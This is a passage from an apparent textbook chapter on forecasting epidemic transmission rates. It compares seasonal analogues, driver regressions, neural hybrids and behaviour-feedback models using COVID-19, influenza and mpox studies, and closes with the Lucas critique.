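If β follows the seasons, its value in the same week last year may be a better guide than last week's value. The method needs several years of data. Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023), in *Learning from the past*, describe an early success with influenza in France. Researchers with 938 weeks of records from 1984 to 2002 looked for past periods that resembled the current one and averaged what had happened next. For one to ten weeks ahead, their forecasts correlated better with the actual regional case numbers than those of autoregressive models, which predict from recent values alone. The researchers forecast case numbers rather than β, but relied on the same yearly repetition.

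A new disease has no earlier seasons, so Morel and colleagues used data from other places. They drew on 27,418 stretches of COVID-19 data, each 56 days long, from 61 countries and regions. To make a forecast, they compared a country's last four weeks with the first four weeks of every stretch and took the median outcome of the 121 closest matches.

For France, Britain and the United States in May 2022, some of the closest matches came from Romania, Hungary and Italy in late 2021, just before the Omicron variant caused steep growth there. Other close matches developed quite differently. Two epidemics can look almost identical for a month and then diverge, which limits how well any rule in this section can forecast.

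### A comparison on COVID-19 waves

*Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves* (Albani, Albani and colleagues, 2022) tested several of these rules with the same SEIR model in New York City, Chicago, British Columbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The paper estimated β for each day, extended it by each rule, and compared the predicted total of new infections with the reported total. It repeated this daily until the end of 2021. The table gives the median error in New York.

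| Rule | 15 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 5 days | 9.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| Linear trend from the last 10 days | 11.5% | 35.3% | 64.1% |
| Repeated 30-day cycle | 21.3% | 41.8% | 72.0% |
| Return to a mean, fitted to the last 30 days | 8.2% | 39.4% | 74.0% |

Return to a mean was the best rule at 15 days but did worse than the plain average at 45 days. One likely reason is that the model estimated its mean from a single month, so it pulled β back towards conditions that were already old. The ranking also varied by place. At 45 days, return to a mean was the best rule in Chicago and British Columbia, with errors of 46% and 36%. In São Paulo it was the worst, at 48%, and the repeated cycle was the best, at 26%.

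The cycle gave poor forecasts at 15 days in the other three places. Albani and colleagues used a sum of sine and cosine waves with seven coefficients, which fitted the past month closely and then repeated it. They attribute the errors to overfitting. There is also no obvious reason why COVID-19 transmission should repeat every 30 days. A fifth rule, which added random noise to the same cycle, gave almost identical errors in New York.

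The paper's main claim for the mean-reverting rule concerns four New York waves, each forecast for about 45 days. The rule's 90% intervals contained the reported totals in all four, while the average's intervals missed them in the second and fourth waves after 20 to 30 days. Albani and colleagues conclude that forecasters should treat transmission as a random process. The results support that conclusion, since the average allows for no random change in β after the forecast date. They are weaker evidence for mean reversion, because the team did not test an ordinary random walk, whose intervals might also have contained the totals. The four periods were also selected, which makes them weaker evidence than the median error over all dates, which was 39% at the same horizon.

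A more detailed model did not solve the problem. When Albani and colleagues repeated the New York test with a version that included age groups and levels of severity, the 45-day error fell from 34% to 30% for the average but rose from 39% to 48% for the mean-reverting rule. They advise treating any forecast beyond 45 days as only qualitative.

### Letting transmission decay along a curve

The last rule includes a reason for R to fall. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Green, Overton and colleagues, 2026) developed it for infections such as mpox, a viral disease that spread in 2022 mainly among men who have sex with men. The number of partners varies enormously from person to person in these networks. The paper cites simulations, based on British survey data, in which about 1% of the men had more than 100 partners in a year.

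People with many partners are more likely to catch an infection early, and they pass it on to more people. Suppose that 100 people in a community of 10,000 have 100 partners each, the other 9,900 have two each, and partners meet at random. By the time half of the highly connected people have caught the infection, only about 1.4% of the others have. Less than 2% of the community has been infected, but R has fallen by almost half. An SIR model with even mixing would lower R by less than 2% and forecast continued growth.

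The estimated β in such a model will therefore drop even if nobody changes their behaviour and the virus stays the same. β is compensating for a missing feature of the model, as it can for a missing exposed group, but here the forecaster has some idea of what will happen next. Green and colleagues describe the fall with a reverse-sigmoid curve:

R(t) = R_floor + (R₀ − R_floor) / (1 + e^(−δ(τ − t)))

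R starts near R₀, falls fastest around day τ, and levels off at R_floor, with δ controlling how steeply it falls. The floor represents transmission between regular partners, which continues after most of the highly connected people have been infected. The forecaster estimates all four parameters from the case counts. A separate factor reduces transmission further as the whole population becomes immune.

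The team compared this curve with four other models. One was a random walk in the logarithm of case numbers, with no epidemic model. The other three used the renewal formula, with R following a random walk, a random walk with downward drift, or an exponential decay that depends on the share of people infected so far. The team made forecasts at ten dates in each of 160 simulated epidemics and in the first mpox waves of London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona.

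The table gives the error for the fourth week ahead as a continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the outcome, here on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Equal numbers of partners | Unequal numbers | Realistic network | Range over five cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk in cases | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.70 |
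| Random walk in R | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.89–1.57 |
| Random walk in R with downward drift | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30–0.61 |
| Decay with share infected | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.36–1.05 |
| Reverse-sigmoid decay | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23–0.37 |

The reverse-sigmoid curve was best in four of the five cities and a close second to the drifting walk in Madrid. The plain random walk in R greatly overestimated cases, especially before the peak, because it projected continued growth when transmission was about to slow. But where everyone had the same number of partners, the plain random walk was easily the best model. The sigmoid's error was about five times as large because it assumed a decline when there was no reason to expect one.

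Tying the decay to the share of people infected worked well in realistic simulations but poorly in most of the cities. Green and colleagues think random fluctuations in early case counts hid the link between that share and R, so the model underestimated how fast R would fall. Its forecasts improved after more data had accumulated. The simulations were also easier to forecast because the forecaster knew the exact population size and generation interval.

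The good results in real cities do not prove that the loss of highly connected people caused the decline. Vaccination and changes in behaviour were also reducing transmission in 2022, and a falling curve can fit their effects just as well. Green and colleagues say that separating these causes would require other data, such as repeated surveys of how many partners people have.

The cause matters because changes in behaviour can reverse. The sigmoid cannot represent a return to higher transmission, because δ must be positive and so R can only fall. All five city datasets stopped after the first wave, so the comparison did not include a return to higher transmission, where this rule would do worst.

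## Projecting the rate from weather, policy and other measured drivers

Rules based on a rate's own history can respond to a change only after it appears in the estimates. A forecaster who knows that schools reopen on Monday could in principle predict the rise in β before it begins. The forecaster would need a formula that links β to the driver (here, whether schools are open) and a value of the driver for every future day.

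### Regressing the rate on a driver

The usual formula is:

log β(t) = a + b·x(t) + z(t)

Here x is the driver, such as temperature, and b is the strength of its effect. The constant a sets the average level, and the remainder z covers everything else that changes β. Because of the logarithm, raising x by one unit always multiplies β by e^b. A model with several drivers has a separate b for each.

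O'Dea and Drake used two drivers in GISST, their state-space model of COVID-19 in California: the time people spent at home, taken from Google's mobility reports, and the number of vaccine doses given. They estimated in April 2021 that 10% more time at home than before the pandemic lowers β by 31%, but the standard error is large, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 49%. The effect of vaccination is even less certain. One dose per person lowers β by 6% in the central estimate, but the 95% interval runs from halving β to almost doubling it.

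The team merged a and z into a single intercept that takes a random step each week, typically about 5%. Even with both drivers in the model, they could not get a good fit without letting parameters change over time. The moving intercept absorbs the effects of measures for which they had no data. It also allows R to fall faster than the loss of susceptible people would suggest, which happens when the most susceptible people catch the disease first. If the intercept were constant, the estimated effects of time at home or vaccination would have to account for all of this.

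In California, the intercept, the part of the rate that no driver predicts, rose in autumn 2020 as the third major wave began. At least part of the change that forecasters most needed to foresee was therefore unpredictable from the drivers.

Keeping a flexible remainder makes b harder to interpret. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (2022) lets both b and z change over time, and warns that a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other, leaving β unchanged. The data then determine β fairly well, but not how much of it is due to mobility.

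O'Dea and Drake used time at home and other drivers to estimate β up to the forecast date, but not to project it. They point out that predicting the drivers could be as hard as predicting the epidemic. Instead, they projected β with a return-to-mean rule, in which the gap between β and γ shrinks by about 6% a day and so halves in 11 days. This gave better forecasts than holding β at its last value, mainly because it overshot the peaks of waves less.

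Even the current value of a driver can be missing. Google's data stopped a few days before each forecast date, and the team filled the gap by repeating the last value. When the data ended on a public holiday, the repeated value was wrong and could distort the forecast, so they had to treat holidays separately.

In a retrospective test using the data available at each date from June 2020 to April 2021, GISST consistently beat a simple baseline. For hospital admissions, it also scored better than the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, the median of many teams' forecasts, at each of 28 daily horizons. Its worst forecasts came in December 2020, when it greatly overestimated cases and admissions.

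### Three conditions for a useful driver

A driver can improve a forecast only if it affects the rate, its relation to the rate stays the same after the fitted period, and the forecaster knows or can predict its future values. An error in the predicted driver causes an error in β. With California's estimate for time at home, predicting a value 5 percentage points too low makes β about 20% too high. If β and γ are both 0.2 per day, the two-week forecast of infections is then too high by a factor of 1.8.

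School terms come closest to meeting all three conditions, as Jackson and colleagues' chickenpox study illustrates. Suppose β is 0.25 per day in term time, γ is 0.2 per day and a six-week holiday cuts β by a quarter. A forecaster who ignores the holiday predicts that infections will grow eightfold over the six weeks, while one who includes it predicts that they will fall to 60% of their current level. The effect is probably smaller for diseases that spread mostly among adults, and school calendars don't include emergency closures.

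Humidity affects influenza, but including it in a model improves forecasts only slightly. In *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017) made retrospective forecasts for 95 US cities over ten seasons, with and without humidity in the transmission rate. When they included humidity, 3.8% more forecasts made one to four weeks ahead were accurate about the peak week, and 4.4% more were accurate about the peak's height.

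More surprisingly, the average humidity for the time of year generally worked better than the observed humidity, possibly because β follows the season more closely than it follows any single day's weather. The average curve may also stand in for other winter changes, such as more time spent indoors. A forecaster who uses the average doesn't need a weather forecast, because the average for next February is already available.

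The relation between humidity and influenza does not hold everywhere. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* (2025) notes that humidity-driven models have improved forecasts in temperate countries, but that researchers understand less about the timing of influenza in the tropics. In the subtropics, the virus can circulate for most of the year. *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* (2019) accordingly uses the humidity-driven model for temperate countries and a somewhat different model for the tropics.

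Mobility data tracked COVID-19 transmission in most countries in spring 2020, but the relation usually changed later. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* (2021) found that transmission fell significantly in 73% of 52 countries when people first began to move about less. After governments relaxed their strictest measures, the relation changed in 80% of countries. In those countries, the median share of the variation in transmission explained by mobility fell from 74% to 30%. A given level of mobility generally went with less transmission than before, presumably because people still kept their distance when they went out.

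Bergman and Fishman (2023), in *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data*, found a similar weakening of the link between mobility and transmission in 99 countries, especially in Europe and Asia over the summer of 2020. The link was also weaker where governments required face coverings. On average, a 10-point drop in mobility went with a drop in R of only 0.05 to 0.07.

In *It's complicated* (2021), Jewell, Futoma and colleagues at Apple studied a year of data from US counties. In spring 2020, sharp drops in mobility often coincided with falling infection rates in the most populous counties, but the association varied considerably in other counties and later in the pandemic. They concluded that mobility does not appear to be a reliable leading indicator. They also found that less flexible models hide most of this variation by averaging over it.

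Government policy often changes the rate, as Dehning and colleagues found in Germany. Bai, Safikhani and Michailidis (2021), in *Hybrid Modeling of Regional COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in the U.S*, fitted data from US states and counties with an SIR model that included step changes, and used an algorithm to find the dates of the steps. Some of the steps fell close to stay-at-home orders and early re-openings. This supports an effect of policy, but 43 states issued stay-at-home orders between 19 March and early April 2020, so a step in that period would fall near an order in almost any state, whatever caused it.

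For short-term forecasts, Bai and colleagues supplemented the steps with terms for neighbouring regions and for patterns in the model's recent errors. These terms sometimes cut the prediction error by around 80%. Forecasters also cannot learn from past policy dates what governments will do next. Announced measures cover perhaps a few weeks, and later ones depend partly on the epidemic.

### Scenarios

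A forecaster who cannot predict a driver can assume a path for it and project the outcome. The result is a scenario, a forecast that holds only if the driver takes the assumed path. The CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases was a scenario because it assumed that conditions would not change.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of meteorological factors and media-driven public awareness*, give examples for influenza in China. In their model, warmth and rain change how fast the virus disappears from the environment, and public awareness, measured by searches on the Baidu search engine, lowers transmission. They fitted it to cases from 2023 and 2024 in eight provinces and regions, then reran 2024 with different weather. In Anhui, temperatures 3 °C lower gave 47% more new cases by late 2024, and temperatures 3 °C higher gave 36% fewer. (The paper's conclusion attributes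 the same two figures to Shanghai.)

Those percentages depend heavily on the model. The transmission rate β has its own yearly cycle, alongside the cycle in the weather, and two years of monthly data can hardly separate the two. If the fit had attributed more of the winter rise to β's own cycle, the estimated effect of the same cold spell would have been smaller.

Liu and colleagues also projected influenza cases for the first half of 2025 and came close to the reported numbers in most provinces. They state that this projection assumes past weather patterns would continue, and they represented those patterns with a smooth yearly curve. The projection's accuracy is therefore good evidence that influenza follows a yearly cycle, but weak evidence for the effect of an unusually cold month.

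To turn scenarios into an ordinary forecast, the forecaster needs a probability for each one. Suppose β will be 0.25 if restaurants stay open and 0.18 if they close, with γ at 0.2. In two weeks, infections will be 2.0 times the present level if restaurants stay open and 0.76 times if they close. With a 30% chance of closure, the average is 1.6, which matches neither outcome. A forecast that gives both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful than the average.

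### Forecasting the policy as well

Vega, Flores and Greiner (2021) built *SIMLR*, a COVID-19 model that supplies such probabilities. It estimates β and γ for each week and predicts the next values from the last three, so a trend can continue. It also tracks three policies: workplace closures, stay-at-home orders and bans on public events. The team assumed that a policy change affects cases two to four weeks later. If a policy changed in that window, the model drops the trend and predicts the same number of cases as in the last observed week.

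For forecasts one or two weeks ahead, the relevant policy changes have already happened, but for three or four weeks ahead, the model estimates the chance of a new one and weights the trend and flat forecasts accordingly. That chance depends on how high cases are, how fast they are changing and how long ago the government last acted. The model gives a government a 10% chance of being ready to act one week after its last change, 50% after four weeks and almost 100% after six. If the government is ready and case numbers warrant tighter or looser rules, the chance of that change is 75–80% in a given week.

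Vega and colleagues set these numbers by hand because no single region had enough policy changes to estimate them. They describe the values as prior knowledge, but they published after the waves in their test, so hindsight may have influenced the choice.

The forecasts covered 39 weeks, from July 2020 to May 2021, for the United States and the six largest Canadian provinces. SIMLR had a consistently lower percentage error than either the trend or the flat forecast alone. In Alberta, for example, cases began to fall in week 22. The trend forecast kept rising, but SIMLR had registered a policy change in week 20 and switched to the flat forecast.

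This switch requires no estimate of how much the policy lowers β. The policy data are useful because they show when the old trend has become unreliable. For the United States, SIMLR was about as accurate as the best of 18 models submitted to the CDC. Only 5 of the 19 models, including SIMLR, did better at three to four weeks than repeating the last observed week.

### Letting a neural network learn the relation

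The regression formula fixes the shape of a driver's effect in advance. Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, let a small neural network learn it instead. In a neural differential equation, the network supplies the speed at which a quantity changes:

dβ/dt = f( β, temperature, humidity, w )

The number w is constant within an influenza season but differs between seasons to account for changes in the strain, existing immunity and people's behaviour. An SEIR model converts β into weekly cases, and training adjusts the network f until these match the reported cases.

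The team had data from ten Italian seasons, 2010/11 to 2019/20. In each of the three tests they present, they trained the network on nine seasons, used the first seven weeks of the held-out season to estimate w and the starting β, and predicted the remaining 21 weeks. The median prediction followed the 2014/15 season well. For 2018/19, the predicted peak was the right height but came almost three weeks early. For 2017/18, it came at the right time but was too low, because no season in the training data had peaked as high.

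This test was easier than a real forecast because the model received the actual temperature and humidity for the whole season, including the 21 weeks it was predicting, and its training data included later seasons. Ziarelli and colleagues found that β rose as humidity fell, in line with earlier research, but they could not clearly identify the effect of temperature. Temperature follows nearly the same path every winter, so the data contain little variation to learn from.

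### EpiNode: drivers made from the case counts

Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, first catalogue four ways of combining neural networks with epidemic models that went wrong:

1. Replacing the epidemic equations with a network. After training on the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic, the network matched that part almost exactly but could not predict the rest, even though it had seen S, I and R.
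2. Training the network to run backwards in time as well as forwards. The forecasts remained poor. With data on I alone, the backward runs added no information about the number of susceptible people.
3. Penalising the network for breaking the epidemic equations. This worked for an SIR epidemic, even with data on I alone. It failed on such data when immunity wore off, as in an SIRS model.
4. Keeping the SIRS equations and letting a network supply their rates. This worked on simulated data but failed on several waves of real influenza-like illness.

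Each of these results comes from one or two example epidemics, so they show that the designs can fail, not that they always will. The last failure is the most relevant here. Fitting the network to past cases does not ensure that its rates will continue correctly into the future.

EpiNode, the team's own model, keeps the SIRS equations and gives the network three signals to follow, all computed from the infection series itself. A method called variational mode decomposition splits the series into components that each oscillate around their own frequency. EpiNode groups the slowest as the trend, the middle ones as the seasonal signal and the fastest as the residual. Up to the last observation, the three add up to the original series. After it, a simple rule extends each one:

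| Signal | What it should capture | How EpiNode extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Immunity, policy, slow changes in behaviour and in the virus | A straight line fitted to the most recent part |
| Seasonal | Climate, school terms, time spent indoors | Repeats the last full cycle |
| Residual | Reporting errors, superspreading, chance | Stays at its past average, close to zero |

Each signal and some of its earlier values feed a separate neural differential equation. Another network combines the three outputs into the transmission rate β, the recovery rate and the rate of immunity loss. The SIRS equations then calculate infections from these rates.

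EpiNode uses no outside measurements, so its signals are not drivers in the sense used so far. Their future values are always available only because the model assumes that the trend continues and the cycle repeats. These are two of the rules for projecting β from its own past, applied here to infections. The seasonal signal also combines the effects of school terms and weather, so a forecaster could not use it to predict the effect of closing schools.

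### What the error reductions depend on

Su and colleagues report errors 21–63% lower than the strongest baseline's. The table gives the typical error in the infected share of the population or, for the real data, in the influenza-like illness series.

| Data | EpiNode | Best baseline listed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated SIRS, constant rates | 0.0022 | 0.0046 (LatentODE) | 52% |
| Simulated SIRS, periodic rates | 0.0195 | 0.0247 (EINN-SIRS) | 21% |
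| Simulated SIR | 0.0223 | 0.0305 (EINN-SIRS) | 27% |
| Simulated SEIRS | 0.0041 | 0.0111 (LatentODE) | 63% |
| Influenza-like illness, one US region | 0.0093 | 0.0209 (KAN-ODE) | 56% |

The team ran the baselines with their default settings, which they disclose in the abstract. For EpiNode, they searched for the best number of components, smoothing and time lags on each dataset separately, and they do not mention a separate validation period when describing the search. Some of EpiNode's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

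Four of the five datasets are simulations. The smallest gain came on the only simulation with changing rates, even though those rates varied periodically, which should suit a model that repeats a cycle. The 63% gain came from an epidemic with constant rates.

The real data are weekly reports from July 2022 to July 2025, and EpiNode used the first 70% for training. The main result therefore comes from one winter in one region, after about two winters of training. EpiNode placed that winter's peak in the right week on average. KAN-ODE, the best baseline in the table, was 28 weeks off, so it probably didn't predict a proper winter peak, and halving its error is a modest achievement.

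The table of scores omits TimeMixer++, a general-purpose forecasting network that predicted the timing of the peak to within one week and its height more accurately than EpiNode did, although its overall error was larger. The comparison also lacks the simplest seasonal forecast, which repeats last year's cases. The sum of EpiNode's three extended signals is already much like that forecast, so scoring the sum would show how much the networks and the SIRS equations contribute.

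In other regions, EpiNode did well where the seasons were regular, but it underestimated the winter surge in two of the ten US regions, where the height of the peak had changed abruptly.

The estimated rates are less convincing than the forecasts. On the simulated data with periodic rates, EpiNode got the direction of change right 67% of the time for β, 51% for the recovery rate, which is about what guessing would achieve, and 41% for the rate of immunity loss. The paper also reports that the estimated rates stayed within their true ranges, but the network can only produce values between limits that the team set beforehand. EpiNode gives no forecast intervals, so a user cannot tell how uncertain each forecast is.

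### When drivers separate

The main objection to using outside drivers is that several often change together. Within a few weeks in March 2020, people travelled less, avoided crowds, washed their hands more and kept their children home from school. A regression on mobility alone will attribute the combined effect to mobility. This error does no harm while these behaviours change together, but it matters once people travel again and keep their other precautions.

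Suppose β falls from 0.4 to 0.16 as mobility drops by 50%, and the regression attributes the whole fall to mobility. Later, mobility recovers to 10% below normal, and the regression gives β = 0.33. Because people still keep their distance, the true β is only 0.2. With γ at 0.2, the model predicts that infections will double every five days when they are actually level.

A randomly varying remainder would correct the estimate of β as new counts arrive, but b would still be too large. If the forecaster expects mobility to return fully to normal, the model will predict a further 20% rise in β, even if the precautions continue.

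People in Colorado cut their time away from home by about 60% between February and mid-April 2020. *Estimating the Impact of Statewide Policies to Reduce Spread* (2021) simulated hospitalisations from the mobility data, and the simulated numbers matched the real ones fairly well until late April. People then began to go out more, but infectious contacts stayed low through June, so the simulated and real numbers diverged. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* describes a similar change in national US data. A study of data up to 20 April 2020 had found a strong correlation between mobility and the growth of cases, but when the same researchers extended their data to September, they found no correlation after April.

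The link also weakened in California during the vaccination campaign. O'Dea and Drake refitted their model every week, and from January 2021 the estimated effect of time at home drifted towards zero. The estimate had also dropped suddenly earlier, when the data first included hospital admissions, which suggests that b had been compensating for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

Seasonal drivers have performed better, since the humidity-driven influenza forecasts by Shaman and colleagues kept a small advantage across ten seasons. But temperature, humidity, school terms and time indoors follow much the same yearly pattern, so a model can forecast an ordinary winter well even if it relies on the wrong one. The mistake would matter in an unusually warm winter, or in a year when schools closed early.

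Forecasters can also let b change over time, as the hospital-admissions model does. This improves the fit to past data, but forecasters then need a future value for b as well as for the driver.

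## When the rate responds to the epidemic

Unlike the school calendar, precautions depend on the epidemic. When cases or deaths rise, people cut their contacts and governments close bars and schools, and both relax once the numbers fall. A forecaster who treats lockdowns as an outside driver has to guess when the next one will come. But if lockdowns and private caution both respond to deaths, which the model already predicts, the forecaster can write that response into the model as a rule.

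### A minimal feedback model

One of the simplest rules is:

β = β0 / (1 + kD)

D is the recent number of deaths per day, β0 is the transmission rate when nobody is dying, and k is the strength of the response.

Take a country of 10 million people with β0 = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 per day, and let k be 0.05. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections stop growing when β has fallen to 0.2, which happens at

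D = (β0/γ − 1) / k = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 deaths per day.

When deaths exceed 10 a day, people are careful enough for infections to fall, and when deaths are lower, they relax and infections grow, so deaths plateau at about 10 a day. If 1% of infected people die, 10 deaths a day correspond to 1,000 infections a day, and immunity builds up so slowly that daily deaths would take more than six years to halve. With a constant β of 0.3, the SIR model instead predicts a single wave with about 58,000 deaths.

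Repeated waves need a delay as well. *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) credits Capasso and Serio with the first epidemic model of this kind, in 1978. They showed that if β falls as the current number of infected people rises, infections still have only one peak. But if people react to deaths, they react late, because deaths lag behind infections. Suppose people die 20 days after they stop being infectious. At 10% growth a day, infections can multiply sevenfold in that time and overshoot the plateau before people react. Deaths then climb well above 10 a day, people stay at home and infections fall. Once deaths have fallen too, people relax and the next wave begins.

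Near the plateau, these waves come about 12 weeks apart, and each is about 40% smaller than the one before. If the delay is longer than about 24 days, the waves keep going until immunity builds up. β0 and k stay constant throughout.

*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar model because COVID-19 deaths in many US states had fallen much more slowly than they rose. In the model, increasing the average time between hospital admission and death from 7 to 28 days produced larger waves.

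In a mild epidemic, kD stays close to zero and β hardly changes. Perra, Balcan and colleagues (2011) note in *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* that models without feedback can do extremely well in mild epidemics but are of limited use when news of the disease changes how people behave.

### A constant rule behind a changing rate

Suppose two forecasters study this country. One fits an SIR model with a random walk for β and finds that β fell from 0.3 to 0.15, then rose to 0.22. The other includes the feedback and finds that β0 stayed at 0.3 and k at 0.05. Both describe the same epidemic, but the second forecaster can also predict the next change in β. Whether a coefficient changes therefore depends partly on what the model leaves out. Similarly, the growth rate changes during an SIR epidemic even when β is constant, because the model tracks the number of susceptible people.

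Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, tested three such rules, including the one above, on COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and Washington, D.C., from March to July 2020. Each rule fitted better than a constant β in at least 18 of the 20 places. In all 20, the constant-rate model gave a lower initial reproduction number than the rule that most consistently performed best, typically by about 1.3. It also gave a higher estimate of the share of people who would eventually catch the disease, by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

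Both errors arise because a constant β averages over a transmission rate that falls during the epidemic. The constant starts too low, and because it never falls, the modelled wave can end only when too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

Pant and colleagues left out places where deaths had not fallen well below their peak by late June, because a single-wave model needs a clear rise and fall. This excluded plateaus, the pattern for which feedback is most useful. They also compared fits to past deaths, not forecasts.

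### Which models forecast COVID-19 deaths best?

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) is the largest comparison of forecasts. It covers 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States and its states and territories, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021 for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. The paper classifies the models by type and compares their errors for the same place, date and horizon. On average, accuracy worsened by 8% for each extra week ahead.

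Statistical models and ensembles were more accurate than most compartmental epidemic models for the first few weeks, but less accurate beyond four or five weeks. The best group at both short and long horizons was compartmental models that reset their numbers of infected people to match the latest data before each forecast. Several of the more accurate models also assumed some change in behaviour or policy. Only one could be confirmed to base that change on its own predictions, by switching restrictions on when projected deaths passed 8 per million people per day.

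These are only correlations, since teams that reset their models may also have been more skilled in other ways. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple SEIR model, SEIRb, with

β = β0 w / (1 + αf)^m

Here w is the weather effect and f is the perceived risk, which follows deaths per head with a delay. The delay can be shorter when deaths rise than when they fall, because people may take up precautions faster than they drop them. With m = 1 and no weather effect, the equation reduces to the minimal rule given earlier.

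They refitted SEIRb every week for 46 weeks in 53 states and territories, then removed one feature at a time:

- Without the feedback, it did significantly worse than the median of all the models' forecasts, and worse than most individual models.
- Without the reset, forecasts suffered only at horizons of up to about eight weeks.
- Without the weather, they got worse mainly at long horizons.

The full model beat the median forecast and ranked second among all models beyond five weeks.

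The feedback may also explain why a crude forecast, that deaths would stay at their latest level, beat many of the models. If people respond to deaths, R cannot stay far from 1 for long. Storvik and colleagues gave a similar reason for assuming a return to R = 1 in Norway.

Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SEIRb after the event, so hindsight may have helped. Epidemics in different states also rose and fell together, so the 46,116 comparisons for each version are equivalent to far fewer independent tests. Comparing SEIRb with and without the feedback is a cleaner test because every version had the same hindsight. But without the feedback, only the weather could change SEIRb's transmission rate. The test therefore shows that feedback forecasts better than a fixed rate, but doesn't show whether it forecasts better than a rate held at its latest estimate.

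### Estimating incentives in four US states

The behaviour-coupled SEIR model by Hong and colleagues does not tie β directly to deaths. It tracks the share of people who take precautions, x:

β(t) = β0(t) (1 − x)

dx/dt = x (1 − x) G

G = (1 − 20i) [a₁x + b₁(1 − x)] + 20i [a₀x + b₀(1 − x)]

β0(t) follows the seasons, i is the infected share of the population, and G is how much better off a person is with precautions than without. The a terms apply when the person meets someone careful, and the b terms when the other person is not. With no infections, only a₁ and b₁ count, and both are negative because precautions then cost more than they bring. As infections rise, a₀ and b₀ gain weight, and at 5% infected they take over completely. If b₀ is positive, the model produces waves. If not, it produces a single large peak.

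The team took the disease parameters from earlier research and estimated the four payoffs from hospital data in Texas, Arizona, California and Colorado, giving recent days more weight. They repeated the estimate with 90, 120 and 150 days of data and forecast from the end of each period.

They also compared the model with a seasonal SEIR model that leaves out x. The table gives the typical error, in infected people per 10,000, for forecasts made from 120 days of data.

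| State | Feedback, 60 days ahead | Seasonal only, 60 days ahead | Feedback, 90 days ahead | Seasonal only, 90 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona | 5.1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Feedback reduced the error by 31–56% in three states but made little difference in Colorado, where the seasonal cycle alone produced another wave. In California, the forecasts missed the timing and height of the second peak.

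The seasonal model is easy to beat. It assumes that nobody takes precautions, although many people did in 2020. In three states it predicted a rapid decline just before infections rose again. A forecast that held β at its latest estimate would have been a harder test. The table also covers only one forecast date per state.

### Self-protection in Germany

Governments and individuals often react to the same numbers, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026), in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*, tried to do so with cases and intensive-care patients in four German states from February to December 2021. They multiplied a basic transmission rate by separate factors for the season, official rules and self-protection. The self-protection factor is

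1 − η / (1 + exp(−δ(r − ζ)))

where r is the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care per 100,000 people. The reduction approaches a maximum of η, reaches half of that at r = ζ, and rises more steeply if δ is large. Earlier German surveys had found that people took more precautions as intensive-care wards filled up, but only up to a point.

The factor for official rules can jump whenever the rules change, but the self-protection curve stays the same all year. If transmission differs between two periods with different rules but similar numbers of patients in intensive care, the model attributes the difference to the rules. If transmission falls while intensive care fills up and the rules stay the same, the model attributes the fall to self-protection.

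At the year's highest intensive-care occupancy, self-protection cut the remaining transmission by between 68% (Rhineland-Palatinate) and 82% (Thuringia). The states differed more in how the reduction grew with occupancy. In Thuringia, the fitted reduction rises from about 6% at the year's lowest occupancy to 80% at two patients per 100,000, then barely changes. In Hesse, it rises gradually from about 33% to 80% over the whole range.

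The data determine the combined effect of rules and self-protection much better than their separate effects. Separating the two requires assuming that a given number of intensive-care patients always produces the same caution. If people grew more careless over the year, some of that change would appear in the model as looser rules. Schulte and colleagues caution that intensive-care numbers are probably a proxy for how threatened people feel, not the direct cause of their behaviour.

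They then simulated the year twice, once without official rules and once without self-protection. Infections were far higher both times, so they concluded that Germany had needed both. But the simulation without rules assumes that people would have followed the same self-protection curve, and the data contain no period with full wards and no rules.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem from Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas was criticising the practice of estimating a model of the economy from past data and then using it to simulate a new policy. The argument goes as follows:

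1. The coefficients of such a model summarise how people decide, for example how much to spend or invest.
2. People decide according to what they expect, including what they expect the government to do.
3. A new policy changes what they have reason to expect, so they will decide differently.
4. The coefficients will therefore change with the policy, and the old ones cannot show what the new policy would do.

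One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies that expect the credit to be permanent have no reason to hurry, but if it usually lasts a year and then disappears for five, they will invest while they can. By a rough calculation, introducing the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect an economist would predict by assuming it was permanent.

A model can forecast well and still be open to this criticism. Lucas accepts that models whose coefficients follow a random walk forecast well in the short term. But the random walk contains no information about how the coefficients would change under a new policy. The same is true of a random walk for β in an epidemic model.

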